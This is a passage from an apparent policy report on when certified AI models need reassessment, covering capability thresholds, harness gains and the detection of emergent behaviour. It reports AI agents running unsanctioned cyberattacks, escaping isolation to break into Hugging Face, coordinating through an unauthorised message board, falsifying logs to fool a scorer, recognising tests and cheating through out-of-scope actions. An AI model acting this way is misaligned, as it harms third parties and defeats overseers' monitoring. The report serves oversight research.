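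These tests let a developer set a warning level below the real threshold, so that a reassessment starts while the existing safeguards still suffice. Scoring partial progress makes this easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. The Decoder reported that the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A warning level set at half the steps would have triggered a reassessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before any model had completed the attack, whereas a pass-or-fail score would have given no warning.

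Dangerous-capability tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and experts may pick the wrong bottleneck to test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model could fail a test of inventing new biological threats and still help an attacker in some other way, or that an attacker could combine two models that each fail alone. Testing also takes time and resources. Bottleneck assessments of models near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks, and threat simulations need so many people and resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

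Developers may use simple tests to help decide whether to run more extensive ones, as under Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice. If the simple tests miss a gain in capability, the developer may never run the tests designed to find it. A developer can reduce this problem by running a short set of dangerous-capability tests on a schedule, whatever the general benchmarks show.

### How far the frontier moves between reviews

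The most useful evidence on how often to reassess a model comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Unlike a percentage score, task length has no fixed maximum, and a doubling means that the model can complete tasks that take people twice as long.

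If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling time of four months, which gives growth of 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold, in six months. METR's January 2026 estimate, based on models since 2024, was a doubling every 89 days, which gives about 4.1-fold growth in six months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on METR's November 2026 update, gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

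AISI makes similar estimates for cybersecurity tasks, using the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two later models exceeded both trends.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
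|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| METR's original chart | 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 2-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

These figures compare successive models. A fixed model does not become able to do longer tasks when a better one is released, so an examiner cannot use the table to estimate how much a certified model has changed in six months. A developer that wants to reuse evidence from its last model for the next one can use the table to see how quickly the two are likely to diverge. The table also helps in deciding how often to test a whole product line.

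The measurements are also too imprecise for a trigger such as "reassess when the horizon doubles". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or almost 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. AISI has the same difficulty, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

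What the trend means outside the tests is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real research task the company's models could manage grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. METR's update gives his argument some support. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Progress seems to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on such tasks automatically.

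Breaking into a computer is a task of this kind, but choosing a research direction is not, and making a pathogen also requires materials and laboratory skill. A single testing interval for all risks therefore seems wrong. Developers should test cyber capabilities more often than the Code of Practice's six-month schedule requires, while six months may be adequate for risks with strong physical barriers.

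### More capability from the same weights

A certified model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three sources. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, which has to manage such gains in its own products.

An inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, so that it can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine the best parts. Goemans and colleagues cite a new method of this kind that brought a small open model, with about four billion parameters, level with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. A systems gain comes from what developers or users build around the model, such as tools, better prompts or a scaffold (software that organises the model's work into steps and may run several copies together). Google's Big Sleep, for example,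 combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues also count narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain, although it changes the model's weights.

An asset gain comes from something that the original testers did not have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. These gains are the hardest to estimate, because the people who hold such assets rarely share them with evaluators. They are also available to far fewer actors than gains from a scaffold, which can spread freely once someone publishes the instructions for building it.

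ARC-AGI-3 gives an unusually clear measurement of a systems gain. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

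The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra reached 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than the same model scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. Changing those two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6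 Astra confirmed that the harness makes a large difference.

A careless comparison can make this effect look like a breakthrough. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. That is still an enormous gain, but a reassessment trigger based on the headline figures would have counted the effect of a different test setup as a gain in the model's capability.

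Outsiders can find such gains too. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its open-source harness. The model scored 30.16 per cent without it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves caution. If it is roughly right, someone with no access to the weights more than tripled the score of a model that Anthropic had already released.

Attackers can use the same techniques that were used on puzzle games. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects performance to keep improving beyond that. A certificate based on the lower limit would cover only what an attacker with very little money could do with the model.

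One objection is that the base model still sets the limit. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known systems gains used models at or near the frontier, but reply that cheaper methods let more people reach a dangerous level even if the highest level stays the same. AISI's evidence suggests that both points are partly right. The Decoder reports that older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early as the token budget rises, while the newest continue to improve steeply past a million tokens. A strong model may therefore have much more room for hidden gains than a weak one, so its certificate should expire sooner, even if both models have the same safeguards and neither will change.

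The certified baseline should also record the harness and token budget that the examiners used. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute maximum capability. Developers could then watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new methods, and try promising ones on models already in use. A published scaffold that works on a similar model would be a specific trigger, and testing it would cost much less than a full reassessment.

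### A stronger version under the same name

Capability can also rise when a developer continues training a model without changing its name. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack. The earlier checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded from this that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

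Ten attempts per checkpoint on the 32-step network are too few, on their own, to justify a claim that the model's success rate doubled. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would still appear about 37 per cent of the time, by a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test). The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI describes the later checkpoint's cyber results as stronger overall.

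It would still justify a closer look. A certificate that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would appear to cover both checkpoints, though the examiners had tested only one. A developer could repeat the relevant tests on each checkpoint before offering it to users, perhaps with more attempts if the first results are ambiguous. Some developers are exploring a quicker method, testing one checkpoint thoroughly and using automated measures to confirm that the next is still similar. The Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider such methods reliable.

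### When another company's model makes the leap

Suppose a competitor's agent completes an attack that no AI system had managed before, while the coding agent's weights, tools and users stay the same. Should the coding agent's developer reopen its assessment?

Whether a competitor's gain in capability is reason to reassess a developer's own model depends on what produced the gain. If the competitor used a better scaffold or a much larger token budget, the method may work on other models, and the developer has good reason to try it. If the gain came from better training, it is weaker evidence about other models. Outsiders often cannot tell which it was, so the developer will have to test its own model.

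When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it treated the model's cyber capabilities as exceptional. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics argue OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. In 2026 results on "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone relying on an assessment of GPT-5.5 would have had good reason to check that assessment against Anthropic's findings.

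AISI's newest test, "Zero Energy", had the opposite result. It simulates a company network with much stronger protection than "The Last Ones" and no route deliberately planted for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models' success would have been a poor guide to the older model's capability, even though all three came from the same company.

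After a competitor's breakthrough, a developer should therefore start with a small test. It can run the task on its own models with the same kind of harness and budget, starting with the model that scores closest to the competitor's. The full file needs reopening only if the model passes or comes close. Help Net Security reports a median cost per solution for "Zero Energy" of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a major developer could afford many such runs. Building the test network is more expensive, so an institute such as AISI would have to make its networks available to developers.

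### Whether noticed jumps come too late

If reassessment starts only when someone notices a jump in capability, the dangerous capability may already be in use. The "Zero Energy" test gives this objection some support. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this test and its successors always did, so a warning level based on the share of successful runs would have been reached at the same time as the real threshold.

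The test's artificial conditions limit what can be concluded about real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. However, AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds or larger budgets could produce stronger results.

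The usual reply is that developers can compensate with safety margins and time limits. Frontier Model Forum recommends both, in the form of a buffer for future improvements in technique and a limited period of validity for test results. The size of the margin follows from the arithmetic of growth. Let T be the task length at which the safeguards stop being sufficient, and W the warning level. The developer tests its newest model every I months and needs L months to complete a reassessment and strengthen the safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of W at one test, so up to I + L months pass before the new safeguards are ready. If task length doubles every D months, the warning level has to satisfy

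W ≤ T × 2^(−(I + L)/D).

With tests every six months, two months to respond and a four-month doubling time, the warning level W is a quarter of the threshold T. If the threshold were a 40-hour task, the warning would have to come at 10 hours, or at only 6 hours with METR's 89-day doubling time. Monthly tests would raise the warning level to about 24 hours at the four-month doubling time. Frequent light tests therefore allow a narrower margin, with fewer false alarms and less temptation to ignore warnings.

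The formula assumes steady growth, but progress on particular tests is often abrupt. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded its earlier trends. The formula also concerns a developer's successive models, whereas the margin for a fixed model has to cover improvements in elicitation, which come in jumps when someone finds a better method. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzle games. A developer could estimate a suitable margin by retesting its older models with the best current methods and comparing the results with those at release. The largest gain would be a reasonable starting point, although future gains might be larger.

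Time limits help only if the reassessment uses current methods and includes at least one test the model has not already mastered. Repeating the original tests on the same weights, with the same harness and budget, will usually produce the original result.

Even then, some jumps will be unexpected, and the damage depends partly on how quickly the developer can respond. The developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it within hours of a bad result. Frontier Model Forum accepts this as a reason to gather some evidence after deployment, but warns that this approach works mainly for risks that grow gradually. It offers much less protection when the first sign of a new capability is a sudden and severe attack. For such risks, the developer should set a low warning level and accept frequent false alarms.

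## How is unexpected emergent behaviour recognised in practice?

A certified model can behave unexpectedly without scoring higher on any test. The coding agent would be an example if it broke into a stranger's server. Researchers often call such behaviour emergent, but they use the word in three senses, and a test for one sense may be useless for another.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In one sense, emergent behaviour is an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Models perform such tasks no better than random guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then perform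 well above chance.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently, scores p^10. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the score rises from 0.6 per cent to 11 per cent and then to 60 per cent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then jumps. With a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives each correct token, many of the published jumps disappeared.

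Later work supports this only in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth measures, because a model can assign more probability to the right option without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. The paper also compares models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that tasks such as modular arithmetic still show abrupt changes in performance whichever metric researchers choose. Others doubt that the abilities are new. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute them to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

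An examiner doesn't need to settle this dispute. If an attack requires ten consecutive steps, a jump in its success rate matters to the victim even if the model improved smoothly at each step. But a smooth measure, such as the number of steps completed in "The Last Ones", gives earlier warning. This kind of emergence matters mainly to developers who want to reuse evidence about a small model for a larger successor.

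Emergent misalignment is a separate phenomenon, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in areas the training did not cover. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in a 2025 experiment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. So flawed code alone is not enough to cause the change, and the context in which the model learns to write it seems to matter.

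The effect has since appeared with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised the share of misaligned answers in its evaluation from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage as broad but uneven across questions. A developer who retests the model only on the subject of the fine-tuning can therefore miss the damage, and a short general test may happen to use only unaffected questions.

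The remaining sense covers behaviour that appears only when a model works for a long time, uses tools or interacts with other agents. Goemans and colleagues expect wide deployment to produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict by studying one model. They give the example of agents in financial markets whose reactions to each other build into a larger failure. A long task can also bring out new behaviour in a single agent. On AISI's "Zero Energy" network, where the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security reports that none of AISI's earlier networks had produced this behaviour. AISI takes it as a sign of better autonomous problem-solving, though the harder network also gave the models more need to work this way.

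### Open-ended testing

In open-ended testing, people or other models explore a system without a fixed list of right answers. Much of this work is now automated. To test OpenAI's models, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A second model played the tools and people in each scenario, further models graded the results, and people checked the grading. This lets a small team observe an agent in hundreds of situations that the team would not have time to build by hand.

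Testers still tend to look where they already suspect a problem. AISI, where most of this team works, based the scenarios on incidents that had already happened. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that finding failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question". Outside evaluators also have little time to explore. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that such evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

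The number of trials sets another limit. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no case in n trials is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After zero cases in 10,000 trials, a rate of about 3 in 10,000 remains plausible. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could then have up to 30,000 cases every day.

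| Trials with no case | Highest plausible rate | Possible cases per day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But the limits could be too low, because they assume that the grader detects every case and that the trials are independent. If the grader detects only half of the cases, the upper limits double. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and the behaviour depends on the scenario, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000. Up to 3 per cent of all scenarios could then produce the behaviour without any of them appearing in the test.

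Evaluators can find rare behaviour with far fewer trials by choosing situations likely to provoke it, but the resulting rate does not apply to ordinary use. A certificate should therefore state whether a rate comes from scenarios chosen to provoke the behaviour or from a sample of normal work, because only the latter can show how common the behaviour is.

### Comparison with the previous version

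Developers release models in series, so they can run the same tests on the old and new versions and compare the results. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In simulated security exercises, it gave the model a difficult challenge on which earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and the instructions named the systems the model could attack.

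GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on outside software projects in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI ran it on fewer scenarios. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and Souly and colleagues found nothing in the prompts that encouraged them. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The runs were simulated, so no real project was harmed.

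Unclear instructions explain some of the result. GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had most often provoked this behaviour in early testing. This fell to 4 of 49 after the team added a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope, but a user who forgets that line might not know it was needed. The model also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs in these scenarios. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval.

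In its own comparison of the two latest models, by contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks from the company's use of Codex, its coding agent. Both findings can be true, because AISI tested a stressful and unusual situation while OpenAI tested everyday work.

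A made-up example shows how an average can hide the difference. Suppose 99.9 per cent of an agent's jobs are ordinary, and the new version misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 of these, down from 2 in 1,000. The other 0.1 per cent are hard security tasks, on which misbehaviour rises from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent. The overall rate falls by more than a third, from 2.1 to 1.3 in 1,000, even though the agent is almost five times as likely to misbehave in the most dangerous jobs. Developers should therefore compare versions separately for each kind of situation, and give most attention to those where a mistake would do the most damage.

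A comparison of versions also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested in cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A new model that cheats as often as its predecessor would look unchanged. Small increases can build up unnoticed if each version is compared only with the last one, so later versions should still be compared with the certified baseline.

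### Staged rollout, usage monitoring and user reports

A staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone gets it, which provides far more trials than any laboratory. If 1 per cent of those 100 million daily conversations go to the new version, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times on the first day, though somebody still has to recognise it.

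In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

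OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update, and it also used such ratings to judge the trial with users. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in the trial. To detect a side effect of training, evaluators need at least one measure that was not used in the training.

OpenAI also tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination caused the problem. This makes it hard to rely on a certificate that covers an update by listing approved components.

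The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came three days after the rollout began, though the expert testers had noticed a problem before launch.

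Users noticed the fault because it was visible in the answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT praised hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. Users are good at spotting changes in tone and judging whether an answer makes sense in their own lives. They are less likely to report behaviour they enjoy, so one person may complain about a flattering answer that another would give a thumbs-up. Users also can't report behaviour they never see, such as an agent's actions on a server.

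Usage monitoring can catch some problems that users miss. A developer can run software over many conversations or agent records and flag those that match a description. But someone has to write the description, and before this update OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy. The company now plans to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics look good, and to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers seem more likely to report an odd answer than people who receive the new version without knowing it.

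### Incident reports and the Hugging Face break-in

Incident reports describe events under real conditions, including combinations of models, tools and people that nobody had tested, but they arrive late. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers, when agents under test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

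The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

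| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in a shared software service | |
| 26 May | One reached the internet without permission | By late May, an internal team had seen message activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy activity brought the service down | OpenAI opened a security incident, without grasping what the messages meant |
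| 8 July | They set up a new message board | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 11–12 July | They broke into Hugging Face and widened their access | |
| 16 July | They were working their way into OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | They gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
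| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and said so publicly |

More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting by OpenAI's staff and the alert that led to an investigation. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. Poor communication was partly to blame, since the people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

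OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a monitor designed before anyone had seen such a message board might have done worse.

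Monitoring also relies on accurate records. Many agents intended to alter the logs of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check them. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and in the cases the investigators saw, they meant to fool the scorer, not a person. But an agent could use the same approach to fool a person, so a monitor should use records that the agent cannot edit.

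Whether the incident undermines a certificate also depends on the test conditions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Agents kept trying riskier methods when problems looked impossible. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A certificate for the hosted service might therefore remain valid, provided that it specifies that software. It would provide little assurance about the same model inside the developer's own research systems, where this incident took place.

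An incident report can only cover what its investigators examined. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked without payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's networks fell outside that period. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

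METR has since set out questions for a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they include whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, whether particular training caused it and whether the agent would have done something worse under other circumstances. The last question is especially useful to an examiner because a certificate has to cover future behaviour as well as harm that has already occurred. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

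Public incident databases cover a wider range of cases, but their entries can be too vague to act on. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, combines a complaint about missing citations in mathematics with a warning about autonomous hacking. An examiner can learn from an entry like this that people are worried, but not which version was involved or whether anyone could repeat the behaviour.

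### The study of model internals

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This could reveal a change before it shows up in any answer. Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning helped predict which evaluation questions would draw misaligned answers after it. If this holds more widely, a developer could use activations to choose the questions for a retest.

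In the study of Llama-3.3-70B, researchers found a pattern of activations linked to honesty in the original model and strengthened it in a version that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method, and honesty rose above its original level. The pattern was therefore still linked to honesty after fine-tuning. This is another reason for optimism about using measurements of a certified model to check later versions, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of damage.

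These methods work best when researchers know what they are looking for. If they can already measure honesty from a model's activations, they can check whether it has changed, but they won't immediately know what an unfamiliar pattern means. They also need access to the weights or activations, which outside examiners of a hosted model often lack. To learn much about behaviour that arises between many agents, such as the division of labour on the message board, they have to study the agents together. For now, it makes more sense to use evidence from a model's internals to decide where to test than to treat it as proof that the model is safe.

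### Models that recognise tests

Every pre-release test is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. In an April experiment, AISI (2026) placed an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

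The effect on the statistics can be severe. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of them. Only the remaining (1 − r)·n trials then provide information, and the highest plausible rate after a clean result becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − r)·n).

If a model shows no unexpected behaviour in 10,000 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, only the other 1,000 provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Across 100 million conversations a day, there could then be up to 300,000 cases of the behaviour, rather than 30,000. If the model recognises every test, the result provides no such evidence. Evaluators rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, and it may suspect a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

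A model that recognises that it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may think the victims are imaginary and behave as if it were playing a game. AISI believes this may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. In some of its reasoning the model described the people in the simulation as real, and in other places it correctly found mistakes in the simulation. The team had tried to limit the problem by having the simulator go back and correct its errors. The resulting estimate is still uncertain and could make the model look better or worse than it is.

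The Hugging Face case makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, because the target was real and some agents recognised this in their reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, while a few refused to take part. So believing that the consequences are real does not reliably prevent such behaviour, at least for the models and test conditions in that incident.

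Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by taking them from actual work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks. These contain the clutter and odd details that invented scenarios often lack. Evidence from ordinary use is better still, because most of it doesn't come from tests. Usage monitoring and incident reports therefore matter more as models get better at recognising tests. A certificate that relies on clean laboratory results should state how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and should list unexplained differences between testing and use as a reason for reassessment.

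### Telling a surprise from an ordinary fault

Every large AI service produces strange answers daily, and a developer can't reassess the model after each one. Four questions help to identify which ones warrant reassessment.

- Severity: how much harm could the behaviour do in the settings that the certificate covers? The answer should include harm that luck or a simulation prevented.
- Repeatability: does the behaviour return when someone recreates the conditions?
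- Breadth: does it appear across different tasks, users or versions, or only with one odd prompt?
- Exclusion: had the assessment ruled the behaviour out, accepted it at a stated rate, or never considered it?

The first question should be whether the examiners' findings excluded the behaviour, because this connects the event to the certificate. If the examiners accepted that the coding agent would write faulty code in 2 per cent of jobs, one faulty program is an ordinary fault, but a rate of 6 per cent is not. If they found that the agent stays within the systems its user names, one confirmed break-in elsewhere contradicts a premise of the certificate. Behaviour that nobody considered needs particular care. Readers of a chatbot's certificate would reasonably assume that the examiners had looked for the main ways in which a chatbot can harm people, even though a developer could argue that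 a certificate that never mentioned sycophancy remains true when the model becomes sycophantic.

For severe behaviour that the assessment excluded or overlooked, a single credible case should be enough to start a reassessment. Waiting to reproduce it would be unwise, because even if it doesn't recur in twenty reruns, its rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent (0.86^20 is about 5 per cent). For less serious behaviour, the developer can reasonably wait until it has reproduced the behaviour and found it in more than one setting. Behaviour that appears in several settings suggests a cause in the model itself, which a filter for one prompt won't remove.

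| Case | Severity | Repeatability | Breadth | Exclusion | Reassess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
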